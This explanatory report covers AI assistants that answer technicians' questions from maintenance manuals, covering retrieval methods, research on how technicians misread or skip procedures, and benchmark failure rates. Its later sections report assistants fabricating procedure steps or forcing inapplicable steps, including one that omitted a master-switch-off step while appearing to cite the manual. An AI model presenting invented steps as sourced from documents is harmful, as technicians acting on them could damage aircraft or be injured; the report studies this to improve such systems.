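# How document-grounded assistants should answer questions about safety-critical maintenance procedures

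## What does a document-grounded maintenance assistant do?

A document-grounded assistant is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that answers from a fixed set of documents supplied by its operator, rather than from its training alone. In maintenance, those documents are manuals, parts catalogs and manufacturers' bulletins. A technician working on an aircraft, a ship's engine, a turbine or a production line types or speaks a question in ordinary words. The assistant searches the documents and replies, usually with a link to the page it used.

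Document-grounded assistants are attractive because they could save technicians time. Aircraft manuals often run to tens of thousands of pages, and *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) cites field reports that technicians spend up to 30% of their working time looking for the right procedure. One job can also draw on many documents. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier tally of 62 maintenance manual sections and 11 supplementary documents, about 6.25 pounds of paper, for a single connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system.

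The technician has to work from the approved procedure, which is the current set of maintenance instructions for that equipment. Once the assistant has found the relevant passage, it can point the technician to it, quote it, reword it, send the question to someone else or decline to answer. The choice matters because the technician may act on the reply without opening the manual.

### From question to answer

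A user might ask what torque the wheel nuts need. Torque is the turning force used to tighten a nut, given here in inch-pounds. Most assistants would answer using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to write the answer.

A full manual set is too long to give the model with every question, so software cuts it in advance into passages, or "chunks". The crudest method, which *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) calls fixed-token chunking, cuts after a set number of words regardless of content, sometimes with an overlap between neighboring passages. This can put a torque table in one passage and the note that governs it in the next.

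Better methods follow the document's own structure. For a test on nuclear handbooks, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes software that treats a line as a heading if its type is at least 0.8 points larger than the body text and it either matches the table of contents or starts with a section number. The software keeps everything between two headings together, including figures, and the passages average about 1,435 characters. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) adds a rule, written for web pages but well suited to maintenance, that a numbered procedure should never be split, however long it is.

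Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the technician asks about the wheel nuts, the model turns the question into a vector *q* too, and the software compares it with each passage vector *p*. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is 1 when the two point the same way. The search can therefore find a relevant passage that shares no keywords with the question. webAI (2026), a US company that sells a maintenance assistant, gives the example of a technician who asks "how tight" and gets a torque section that doesn't contain the word "tight". Keyword search has trouble with such questions, and also when one manufacturer writes "washer" and another "spacer" for the same part.

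A table row on its own contains little context for the embedding model to encode. One remedy, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is to have a language model write a short note on where each passage sits in its document, then add the note to the start of the passage before computing the vector. According to *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), engineering teams report gains of 5 to 15% in retrieval precision from this method. It does not connect facts in separate documents.

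Ha and colleagues instead treated each page of the 961-page manual for the Cessna 172, a small training aircraft, as an image, which keeps tables and diagrams whole. Their software represents each patch of the image as a vector. For every word or word fragment in the question, it finds the best-matching patch on each page, then adds up those match scores to score the page. On 400 test questions, the right page ranked first 69% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. For questions about diagrams, the right page ranked first only 47% of the time.

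The first search result is often wrong, so many systems retrieve extra candidates and re-rank them. In Jo's system, a language model receives the question and 50 candidate tasks, each with its number, title and place in the manual, and may return only a new order for the list. If it returns anything else, the system keeps the original order. Jo tested this on 49,643 generated questions about Boeing 737 manuals. Re-ranking put the right task first for 79% of questions, up from 61%, and in the top five for 92%, up from 85%.

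A model writes an answer only after the search is done. Ha and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the question and the top five pages. Asked for the torque range for half-inch steel tubing, it correctly answered 450 to 500 inch-pounds and named the table and column. Search and answer together took about 17 seconds on average and cost less than a cent in model fees. This question is close to the best case for such a system because the whole answer is in one cell of one table. The wheel-nut question is harder because of how manuals are put together.

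### What an approved procedure contains

An aircraft maintenance manual is organized as a tree. In the Air Transport Association (ATA) numbering scheme, chapter 32 covers landing gear. In the manual Jo describes, a technician goes from there through the brake system and the gear brake to reach removal task 32-41-41-000-801. The matching installation task has its own number. Titles can be nearly identical, as with "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal", so a task's position in the tree helps identify it.

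Below its title, a maintenance procedure gives the information the technician needs before starting work. ICON Aircraft's *Nose Landing Gear (NLG) Wheel Installation*, a procedure for the A5 light aircraft, lists the aircraft it covers (all serial numbers), the certification the technician must hold, a special jacking fitting, the axle, spacer and bolts, and a thread-locking compound. The job starts with a complete wheel and tire assembly, for which the procedure directs the technician to the wheel manufacturer's manual.

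The serial numbers specify applicability, meaning the models, serial numbers or configurations for which an instruction is valid. Some manuals show it on every page. A torque page in the *Maintenance Manual* (2022) for the Savannah S, another light aircraft, lists the applicable serial numbers in its header, next to the revision number and date. The date matters because manufacturers change procedures, and an old copy looks just like a current one.

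The steps come next, in the order the technician must do them. Warnings concern injury to people, and cautions concern damage to equipment. By convention, both appear before the step they apply to, so that the technician reads them in time. Figures show where the parts are. Cross-references point to other tasks and to many other documents. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) lists among them the illustrated parts catalog, service bulletins from the manufacturer, and airworthiness directives, which are binding orders from an aviation authority.

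### What a passage loses when it leaves the page

Parker Hannifin's *Wheel Assembly Torque Values*, from the company's manual for light-aircraft wheels and brakes, has a table that lists 75 inch-pounds for one wheel-nut part number and 90 for another. According to a note above the table, the value depends on the hardware fitted, the table is for reference only, and technicians should for now follow the nameplate on the wheel. An assistant that retrieves the table without the note will accurately copy a torque value that the manufacturer has told technicians not to rely on.

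Torque figures in other manuals are also easy to misapply. Aquila's *Maintenance Manual* has a table of standard torques that applies only where the instructions for the job give no torque of their own. A question about torque will closely match that table, but only the procedure for the job shows whether the table applies. In the Savannah manual, the tolerances are one-sided. One wing-strut bolt takes 6.5 newton-meters, plus nothing and minus 0.5, so 6.5 is the maximum, while a nut in the flight controls takes 10, plus 5 and minus nothing, so 10 is the minimum. A reply that gives only "6.5" or "10" leaves out the tolerance, which is part of the instruction.

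An assistant can also leave out safety steps or put steps in the wrong order. Ha and colleagues asked their Cessna assistant how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The search missed the page with the procedure, but the pages it returned included the next one, which had only a diagram. The model used the diagram to write a plausible five-step procedure. It left out the first step of the approved procedure, which is to set the master switch to OFF. It also put disconnecting the cable first, whereas in the manual that comes last, after the antenna has been unscrewed and pulled away from the fuselage.

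### Five possible responses

An assistant can respond to the wheel-nut question in five ways. The replies below are examples based on the Parker Hannifin page. The fourth assumes that the nameplate has worn away, and the fifth assumes that nobody has loaded the manual for this wheel.

| Response | What the assistant does | Reply to "What torque do the wheel nuts take?" |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Shows where the procedure is and leaves the reading to the technician | "See page A-8 of the wheel and brake manual, note 7 and the table under it." |
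| Quote | Reproduces the approved text word for word | "Note 7: 'In the interim, follow the wheel assembly nameplate for torque value.'" |
| Paraphrase | Restates the approved text in its own words, which includes summary and simplification | "It depends on the nut and washer. Use the figure on the wheel's nameplate, not the one in the table." |
| Defer | Passes the question to a named person or body with authority to answer it | "With no readable nameplate, this is a question for Parker Hannifin's Technical Services Hotline." |
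| Refuse | Declines to answer, with a reason | "I can't give a torque, because the manuals loaded here don't cover this wheel." |

The assistant might also ask which wheel and which nut the technician is working on. Asking for clarification, deferring and refusing all count as abstaining, because none of them gives the technician a procedural answer.

Researchers have built aviation systems around each of the first three. Jo's system only locates tasks. It shows a ranked list, and the technician opens the chosen task in the airline's usual manual viewer, because Jo interprets the regulations as requiring technicians to read the certified manual itself. Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline tried it in 197 searches. The right task was among the first ten results 91% of the time, and a search took 18 seconds on average, compared with the six minutes or more that the technicians estimated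 for their usual methods. However, Jo gave them the official task title and asked them to put it in their own words, so the test shows how fast people can find a task they have already identified, which is easier than starting from a fault.

To quote a document, the language model in *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) outputs only the document's identifier and the positions of the passage's first and last words, and ordinary software copies the passage. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it cannot reword it. The Cessna assistant writes its own answers, so most of its output is paraphrase.

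### Assistants in use in 2026

webAI's product, Frontline, runs on an iPad with no network connection and, according to the company, can search a 34,000-page manual set for one aircraft type. It normally writes an answer and attaches the source page, but customers whose rules forbid generated text can have it show the pages alone. webAI reports 88.9% accuracy on 166 questions about a set of Air Force technical orders, which leaves roughly one answer in nine wrong. It also reports that document searching during one engine change fell from as much as 16 hours to as little as 20 minutes. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* traces that figure to one unnamed European regional operator. The 16 hours are hard to reconstruct, since webAI's *You Don't Have to Search Manuals Anymore* counts 37 trips to the documentation at around fifteen minutes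 each, or a little over nine hours. Neither figure measures whether technicians noticed the wrong answers, or whether the work itself came out better or worse.

The large aircraft makers have announced AI projects that deal less directly with answering technicians' questions. In May, Airbus (2026) announced an agreement with the French AI company Mistral that covers automating the production of technical documents. The announcement does not mention answering technicians. In October, Boeing (2026) announced Dataliner, an AI platform for airline data. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026) reports that Dataliner will underlie Maintenance Performance Toolbox, which mechanics can already use to search Boeing manuals and filter them by individual aircraft. Neither the Airbus announcement nor the French report on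 Dataliner gives accuracy figures.

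## How do technicians misread, skip and depart from written procedures?

US regulations require anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Technicians often do something else. Researchers use the term "failure to follow procedures" for any departure from a written maintenance instruction, intended or not. The term covers forgetting to fit a pin as well as knowingly skipping a test because the aircraft is due to leave.

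These habits affect which questions technicians ask a document-grounded assistant and what they do with the answers. None of the research on these habits tested an AI assistant, so any conclusions about assistants are inferences.

### How common is it?

*Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), written for the FAA, draws on more than 200 publications. It estimates that failure to follow procedures contributes to between 40.5% and 87% of all maintenance-related events.

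The range is so wide partly because it comes from thirteen publications, dated 1995 to 2016, that used different databases and covered different aircraft and years. Accident databases hold a small number of thoroughly investigated events, while voluntary reporting systems hold many more. The voluntary systems include only events that somebody chose to report, and nobody can tell how representative those are.

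The figures probably vary partly because the definition is so broad. Eggerling (2010), in *Maintenance Documentation*, an Airbus briefing note, points out that every scheduled task has a written procedure. Almost any mistake on a scheduled task is therefore a departure from a procedure. Key and colleagues' examples range from wrongly fitted parts to missing signatures, and a researcher who counts all of these will get a much higher figure than one who counts only deliberate shortcuts.

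Another problem is that the review gives the same range, 40.5% to 87%, for unintentional errors alone as for errors and deliberate violations combined. It gives a separate range of 15.5% to 47% for violations. One event can involve both, but it would be odd for the combined range to match the range for errors exactly. The review is good evidence that these failures occur in a large share of recorded events, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

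*Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002) describes an earlier analysis of maintenance incidents reported to NASA's aviation reporting system. Documented procedures played a part in 60% of the reports from 1986 to 1992 and 45% of those from 1996 to 1997. Wrong information was a factor in only a few. More often the technician had not looked at the manual, had misunderstood it, or had used another method instead. An assistant has an obvious opportunity to help when a technician misunderstands the manual, but much less when the technician never looks at it.

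### Misreading

In September 1998, Australia's air safety investigators sent a questionnaire to 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers, as certified technicians are called in Australia. *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, by Hobbs and Williamson, reports on the 1,359 replies, a response rate of about 29%. One part listed 48 shortcuts and mistakes and asked how often the respondent had committed each in the last year or so. Five of the items directly concern documents.

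| "How often have you..." | Never | Very rarely | Occasionally | Often or very often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Been misled by confusing documentation | 5.5% | 26.4% | 50.4% | 17.0% |
| Not referred to the manual on a familiar job | 7.8% | 18.1% | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| Not referred to the manual on an unfamiliar job | 64.6% | 27.8% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Not referred to the parts catalog when choosing a part | 36.7% | 28.1% | 23.5% | 10.3% |
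| Done a job a better way than the manual's | 18.1% | 33.6% | 37.0% | 9.7% |

Two-thirds of respondents said that documentation had misled them at least occasionally. About half had started a job the wrong way because they did not realize that the aircraft or system differed from what they were used to. A technician who makes this kind of mistake about applicability does not know that there is anything to check.

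Technicians seem to recover from most of this confusion. Respondents blamed poor documentation for only 4% to 5% of the 610 safety incidents they described, compared with 21% to 23% for pressure.

Chaparro and colleagues surveyed US technicians in 2001 and found that technicians can consider a manual accurate and still have trouble using it. They collected 377 questionnaires, mostly from experienced staff at major airlines, and interviewed maintenance personnel at three sites. Just over half of respondents (54%) had rarely or never found an error in the text, and 74% rated the information's usefulness good or very good. But unclear or misleading procedures had led 25% to adjust or rig a system incorrectly (rigging means setting up controls and their linkages) and 20% to assemble a component incorrectly, and 18% reported damaged parts as a result.

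The 25% figure includes everyone who said this happened at least occasionally. The equivalent figure in the Australian survey is about 6%. The two surveys had similar results on other questions, such as how often technicians choose parts without checking the catalog, so the gap may come from the wording or from real differences between the manuals. Self-reports are more useful for showing that a problem exists than for measuring it.

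In the interviews, technicians complained most often about finding the right procedure and working out whether it applied to the aircraft. Two aircraft of the same model can have different parts, and modifications continue after delivery, so technicians had to check each option against the aircraft's registration number. Some said that searching took up to half of their time on a job. To avoid repetition, manuals also refer readers to subtasks elsewhere, sometimes for only a few of the steps, and readers can lose their place or miss a step each time they follow a reference.

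Those complaints date mainly from the time of paper manuals. Eggerling notes that Airbus's electronic viewer can filter the text for one aircraft and link procedures to illustrations, which should have made some searching easier. But one engine change showed that the viewer doesn't make a badly ordered procedure clearer.

Researchers watched that job for ADAMS, a European project on aircraft dispatch and maintenance safety whose findings date from 1999. Early on, the technicians had to pull 58 circuit breakers. A warning required them to open certain breakers before others, because otherwise a fuel valve would open and fuel might escape. The warning was on one page and the list of breakers was on the next, arranged by panel layout rather than in the safe order. The technicians noticed the warning but did not follow it when they pulled the breakers, and fuel spilled.

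Technicians also misread diagrams. At a large UK airline, a technician who had the manual and its diagrams went into the forward cargo bay to replace a valve and removed a panel on the wrong side. That panel had a label for the cabin trim valve, while the label for the cargo trim valve, on the other side, was in poor condition. A second look at the diagram revealed the mistake.

When a manual is confusing, technicians usually ask somebody. In the US survey, 78% had asked another technician for this reason. Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, quotes a report of this going wrong. A technician asked a colleague how to service a Boeing 727's constant speed drive, which keeps the aircraft's generator turning at a steady rate. The colleague pointed out where to connect the servicing line and where the carts were. The technician took a cart labeled as engine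 oil and put the wrong oil in the drive. The colleague had answered the question but left out something the technician needed to know.

If technicians take such questions to an assistant, they will probably ask about confusing passages far more often than clear ones. A test that draws its questions evenly from the manual would then overstate how well the assistant performs in use. Quoting a confusing passage word for word also leaves it confusing. In the engine-change case, an assistant could have put the warning and the list in one reply, removing the page turn, but neither exact quotation nor simplified language would have corrected the order of the breakers.

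The Australian finding about unfamiliar configurations suggests that an assistant shouldn't wait for the technician to mention the serial number, because a technician who assumes that this aircraft is configured like the last one won't think to mention it.

### Skipping

Technicians are much more likely to work without the manual on familiar jobs than on unfamiliar ones. In the Australian survey, about 40% said they often or very often did so on a familiar job, while 92% said they never or very rarely did so on an unfamiliar one. Similarly, 86% in the US survey said they never or rarely worked without the manual on an unfamiliar job. Key and colleagues cite the 40% figure as evidence that technicians rarely refer to procedures, but leave out that the question was about familiar jobs.

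Hobbs cites an analysis in which line maintenance staff, who work on aircraft between flights, spent 15% to 20% of their time on work packages they had never done before.

Technicians skip written procedures partly because finding and reading the right page interrupts the repair, which is their main task. Researchers who observed and interviewed 13 aircraft technicians concluded that safety, legality and efficiency conflict when a technician decides whether to consult a document. If so, a technician who has done a job fifty times may see little safety benefit in reading the page again, which leaves the law as the main reason to spend the time. The researchers called their work exploratory, and 13 technicians are too few to show how widely this explanation holds.

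Paris, Casanova and colleagues (2024), in *Differences between Experts and Novices in the Use of Aircraft Maintenance Documentation*, used eye-tracking glasses to record how 22 helicopter technicians read a 21-page paper procedure for inspecting a brake unit. Ten had at least 20 years of experience, and the other twelve were trainees with about seven months. The researchers obtained usable gaze data from 17 of the 22.

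Everyone consulted the manual, and each look lasted an average of 10.8 seconds. That is enough time to read roughly 36 to 72 words at 200 to 400 words a minute, the range the researchers give for good readers. Trainees looked at the manual 202 times and experts 88 times. While removing parts, trainees read for an average of 24.7 minutes and experts for 5.6 minutes. Across the whole job, experts spent 71.6% less time reading than trainees.

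Both groups read most at the start. In the first of the nine steps, trainees spent 55.6% of their time on the document and experts 22.1%. Paris and colleagues think technicians use this early reading to plan the whole job. An earlier pilot by Paris, Casanova and colleagues, *Analysis of the Use of the Maintenance Documentation Using Eye-Tracking*, fits that view, though it involved only one technician. The technician read for about nine and a half minutes during a 97-minute task, and more than half of that reading was in the first two stages. After those stages, the technician removed the brake unit without looking at the manual. Later looks were short, and the researchers suggest the technician was checking specific information such as a torque value. The ADAMS researchers had also concluded from their engine change that people consulted manuals more for facts than for techniques.

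These technicians all used the procedure, but they knew that someone was recording their gaze, received the right procedure at the start, and had no time limit. Their behavior is weak evidence that technicians would use it on a night shift with an aircraft due out at six. The researchers also did not analyze which passages each person read, so nobody knows whether the experts skipped anything important.

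Technicians sometimes skip steps because they forget them, not because they decide to. Memory lapses were the most common unsafe act in the airline incidents that Hobbs and Williamson collected, at 21%, compared with 16% for procedure shortcuts. In one example from Hobbs, a technician fitted a locking pin to an aircraft's nose gear as an extra precaution. While the technician was putting the equipment away, a catering worker asked for help with ground power at another gate. The technician forgot the pin, and the aircraft took off and could not retract its nose gear.

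An assistant that waits for questions would not have helped there, since people don't ask about a step they have forgotten. It would probably get few questions about familiar jobs, where most skipping happens. Its regular users would be trainees, people doing a job for the first time, and experts who want one number.

Faster lookup might change these habits for better or worse. A technician who can check a torque in ten seconds may do so on jobs they used to do without opening the manual. But a technician who used to look up that torque in the procedure, and saw the warning above it, may now see only the number. Trainees have more to lose from this, because they rely most on the early read-through, and a series of short answers doesn't show them how the whole job fits together. The eye-tracking results can't show which effect would be larger, but they do suggest that a reply to someone in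 the middle of a job should state any condition on the answer in its first few dozen words.

### Doing the job another way

Many technicians who know what the manual says think it describes the job badly. Key and colleagues report that only 18% agreed that the manual describes the easiest way to do a procedure, and only 13% that it "understands" how they do maintenance. Both figures match the survey by Chaparro and colleagues, in which only about half disagreed with each statement (47% and 54%) and about a third were neutral. Still, 62% said they had done a job in a way they considered better than the manual's, and 64% said they had found their own way because the manual was unclear.

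The ADAMS researchers asked technicians about the task they had just done. According to Hobbs, 34% acknowledged doing it in a way that went against the formal procedure. Asking about one recent job is better than asking how often something happens in a year, but the result still depends on technicians admitting that they departed from the procedure.

Their reasons, as Eggerling summarizes them, were mostly practical. Some found the steps unclear or had to use trial and error. Others thought they could safely combine steps, leave some out or change their order. They also said that some steps existed only because of a past incident, and that following the manual exactly would make them miss deadlines.

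Technicians keep private records of what works. Hobbs reports a survey in which about half of airline maintenance technicians had used a "black book", an informal source such as a personal notebook, in the previous six months. Among railway locomotive mechanics the share was about 70%, one of the few signs in this research that the habit extends beyond aviation. A black book may contain a useful tip that the manual lacks, but it may also contain a torque value that the manufacturer has since changed.

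Observation does not rely on what technicians remember and admit. At the engineering subsidiary of a large UK airline, seven maintainers trained as observers followed colleagues through 56 routine line checks, each lasting about two and a half hours. They recorded errors in 86% of the checks, with an average of 2.5 per check. Procedural errors made up 79% of the total, and the most frequent error was failing to use a checklist or worksheet, which happened in half of the checks.

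Technicians generally used checklists for weekly checks, which the records department wanted to archive, but not for daily and preflight checks. They said the lists were too long, followed the wrong order and included tasks that nobody could finish in the time allowed. The airline set up a group to review the checklist design.

In 34% of the checks, an error led to what the observers called an undesired state, a situation that reduces or could reduce safety margins, such as certifying a check with items still undone. The term does not mean damage or an accident, and most errors had no consequences. The observations come from one airline, and people may take more care when a colleague is watching, although almost all of the technicians said they had felt comfortable and none reported behaving differently.

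If procedural errors turn up in most uneventful checks, finding one behind 40.5% or even 87% of events, as in the FAA range, does not by itself show that such errors are dangerous. The counting methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Better evidence of danger comes from Hobbs and Williamson, who found that respondents with an airworthiness problem in the previous year also reported more procedure shortcuts than average, but no more memory lapses or mistakes. That is only a correlation, and the same people reported both the problems and the shortcuts.

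Some technicians who use an assistant will therefore already know the approved step and disagree with it. Repeating the step won't persuade them, and changing a procedure requires a formal process. Technicians may also use the assistant as a new kind of black book. Someone who asks for the quickest way to do a job may get a fluent answer that leaves out steps but looks as if it came from the manual. If the assistant learns from users' notes, one person's workaround could reach every user.

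A record of the questions technicians ask an assistant could help an airline find problems in its manuals. In the US survey, 53% of technicians said that they reported manual problems only occasionally, rarely or never, and many complained that nothing happened when they did. If twenty people ask an assistant about the same step, the airline has a good reason to review that step, even if none of them files a report.

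### Time pressure, supervision and blame

Much of this behavior makes sense given what employers ask for. Key and colleagues cite surveys in which 75% to 80% of maintenance personnel believed they could not finish a job on time if they followed every procedure. In another survey they cite, 74% said time pressure was likely to harm compliance with safety rules, and 70% said the same of staffing levels.

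Hobbs gives an example in which the technicians had read the manual correctly. An Airbus A320 arrived with its nose landing gear strut completely deflated. The previous station had found the same fault and done a quick service, and the manual required a full service at the next opportunity. Two mechanics wanted to do the full service, but the station's maintenance manager insisted on another quick one, and the aircraft left. An assistant that quoted the requirement would have told the mechanics what they already knew.

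Managers often send mixed signals about shortcuts. In the Australian survey, 69% of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get a job done, and only 38% believed their management discouraged shortcuts. The rest thought managers tolerated them or didn't know. Technicians in the ADAMS study said managers ignored shortcuts but left the technician responsible if something went wrong. In the US survey, 30% had seen a colleague take the blame for a mishap that began with a hard-to-interpret manual.

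Long hours make mistakes more likely, regardless of the manual. More than 10% of the Australian respondents had worked for over 20 hours at a stretch at least once in the previous year.

Several analyses that Key and colleagues cite found supervisory problems in about 60% of maintenance-related events and wider organizational problems in 13.7% to 26.7%. One event can have several causes, so these categories overlap with each other and with individual error. The shares also depend heavily on how far up the organization the investigator looked. The usual response has been to blame the technician and order more training, but training alone does not reduce these failures, according to the review.

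Some experimental evidence supports improving supervision instead, though most of it comes from outside aviation. In one study, researchers coached supervisors to talk about safety. In one coached group, the share of conversations with workers that mentioned safety rose from 6% to about 60%, and safety performance improved compared with a control group. Key and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether this works in aircraft maintenance.

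An assistant can reduce some of the time pressure on technicians by cutting search time. They might use the saved minutes to follow the procedure more closely, but a manager could just as easily shorten the time allowed for the job, and technicians would again have the same reasons to skip steps.

### The 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas

In 2011 a Eurocopter AS350 B2 helicopter crashed near Las Vegas, killing the pilot and four others. Key and colleagues use the crash to show how several causes can combine, drawing on the 2013 findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

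The Board found three failures in the maintenance. First, the technician did not follow the guidance on when a self-locking nut may be reused. This type of nut grips the bolt so that vibration won't loosen it, but the grip can weaken with use. Second, a split pin, which goes through a bolt to stop the nut from coming off, was missing or badly fitted. Third, the inspection after the work was inadequate, so nobody caught either problem.

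The Board identified fatigue, the company's work scheduling and a lack of detail in the technical documentation as factors behind these failures. Its database nevertheless lists the accident as a "maintenance failure", a label that leaves out the scheduling and the documentation.

A document-grounded assistant might have helped most with the nut, though this is a guess. A technician unsure about reusing it could have asked, and the assistant could have found the guidance if somebody had loaded the right document. It would have made no difference to a technician who thought the nut looked fine and saw no reason to ask.

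The pin error is harder for an assistant to prevent, because a technician who has forgotten a pin, or believes it is in place, has no reason to ask about it. A checklist or an inspector has to catch that kind of error, and in this case the inspection failed too.

An assistant might have been a hazard because the documentation lacked detail. It could have reported that the documents did not cover the point, or written a plausible procedure of its own, as the Cessna assistant did when its search missed the page on removing an antenna. A tired technician would have struggled to notice that the procedure did not come from the documents. The employer was responsible for fixing the fatigue and the schedule that contributed to it.

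## How do answers drawn from the right documents go wrong?

An assistant can have the right manual loaded and still give a wrong answer. The search may miss the page the technician needs, or the language model may receive the right page and leave something out, misread a drawing or choose a step that doesn't apply. The table shows six kinds of failure, illustrated with invented replies to the wheel-nut question about the Parker Hannifin page. The right answer to that question was to follow the nameplate on the wheel.

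| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task retrieved | The search returns a procedure for a different job | The reply gives the torque for the brake bolts |
| Wrong applicability or revision | The instruction is genuine but covers another configuration, or a newer one has replaced it | "90 inch-pounds", which belongs to a different nut |
| Fabrication | The reply names a step or value that the documents do not contain | "110 inch-pounds" |
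| Forced mapping | The reply gives a real step that does not apply to what the technician reported | The technician reports a cracked wheel, and the reply gives the next tightening step |
| Omitted step or warning | The reply leaves out something the technician needs | "75 inch-pounds", without the note about the nameplate |
| Misread figure | The model takes the wrong information from a drawing or diagram | The reply points to the wrong nut in the drawing |

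One failure can cause another, as when a missed page led the Cessna assistant to make up steps for removing an antenna and leave out the master switch. The answer, which Ha and colleagues print in full, ends by telling the technician to look for leftover hardware such as vibration dampeners, a step that isn't in the approved procedure. The only sign of a problem was the answer's opening reference to "the provided figures and diagrams".

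### When the search finds the wrong page

Procedures in a manual set often share a part, a symptom or a whole sentence. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) describes ship manuals in which one symptom leads to two different repairs. If the vibration readings from a pump are missing, the cause may be a bad cable connection, which the technician should check and restore, or a faulty accelerometer (the vibration sensor), which the technician should replace. The manual describes the symptom in identical words for both causes, so a search on those words cannot distinguish the two procedures. An assistant that returned only the second procedure could lead a technician to replace a working sensor.

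When software cuts a manual into passages, it can separate a step from the equipment model it belongs to, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOPRAG*. The step still reads clearly, so a technician could carry it out on the wrong machine. Their system records which equipment, alarm codes and causes go with each procedure and uses those links in the search.

Old revisions cause a similar problem. Ha and colleagues note that the operator has to repeat the search processing for each new edition. If the operator adds the new edition without removing the old one, the search covers two nearly identical passages, and ranking them by similarity doesn't favor the newer one. None of the tests described below included both an old revision and the current one, so they don't show how often this happens.

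### A real step that does not apply

*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a technician reports something the procedure doesn't cover. The test put the whole procedure in the model's instructions, so a failed search could not have caused any of the errors.

The researchers started with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a maker of consumer products, covering subjects such as conveyor belts and robots that place parts. Each flowchart has between 7 and 60 steps. A language model wrote the technicians' lines, some with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried message. The researchers then built 838 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, every report fits the flowchart. The other is the same except for added reports and questions that do not fit, 1,654 across all the pairs.

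The researchers treat each flowchart as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of steps and *E* is the set of arrows between them. Each arrow *e* is labeled with an observation ℓ(*e*), such as "yes" or "pressure low", and the technician follows the arrow whose label matches what they observe. A report entails an observation if a reasonable person would take the report to confirm it. A report is on-procedure if it entails the observation on one of the arrows leaving the current step, and the correct answer is the step that arrow leads to. If the report entails none of those observations, it is off-procedure, and no step in the flowchart is correct.

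Call the step that the model names *â*. For an off-procedure report, there are three possible results:

- **Fabrication:** *â* is not in *V*. The model has named a step that the flowchart does not contain.
- **Forced mapping:** *â* is in *V*, but the report entails no arrow leading to it. The step is real, and the technician gave no reason to choose it.
- **Correct abstention:** the model names no step. It recognizes that the report falls outside the procedure and asks for clarification, redirects the technician or passes the problem on.

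One question in the benchmark is whether a part is correctly placed on its insert, a fitting that holds it. Suppose that "yes" leads to "Check the clamp pressure" and "no" leads to "Reposition the part" (both steps are invented for this example). A technician who reports that the part is crooked has in effect answered "no", so the correct next step is to reposition it. But if the technician reports only that the insert has a crack down the left side, that implies neither "yes" nor "no".

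| Reply to the report of a crack | Is the step in the flowchart? | Does the report lead to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the insert." | No | No | Fabrication |
| "Reposition the part." | Yes | No | Forced mapping |
| "This procedure doesn't cover a cracked insert. Stop and ask your supervisor." | No step named | Not applicable | Correct abstention |

The fabricated step might be sensible advice here. Although the forced mapping comes from the manual, it sends the technician back to put a part on a cracked insert. If the technician then says the part is straight, the correct next step is to check the clamp pressure, but a model that has already moved on to repositioning the part may continue from there.

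The benchmark's own version of this report is less clear-cut because it begins, "The part is positioned right, but the insert itself has a crack". The first half seems to answer "yes", which would make the report on-procedure by the researchers' definition. They had a model screen the added reports and discarded more than 400 that entailed an arrow, but they kept this one. If there are many like it, the benchmark somewhat overstates forced mapping, because it counts a model as wrong for acting on the half of the report that fit. A reply that addressed the clamp pressure but ignored the crack would still be poor.

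The researchers tested ten models. In the table below, the "right next step" column covers on-procedure reports, and the next three columns cover off-procedure reports. "Recovery" is how often a model named the right step on the turn immediately after a fabrication or forced mapping.

| Model | Right next step | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct abstention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
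| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
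| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Fabrication ranged from 2.2% to 8.6% across the models, and forced mapping from 15.7% to 67.4%. A low rate of one did not guarantee a low rate of the other. GPT-OSS 120B fabricated least but still forced a step onto 43.1% of the off-procedure reports. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, since Llama 3.3 70B beat both later Llama 4 models.

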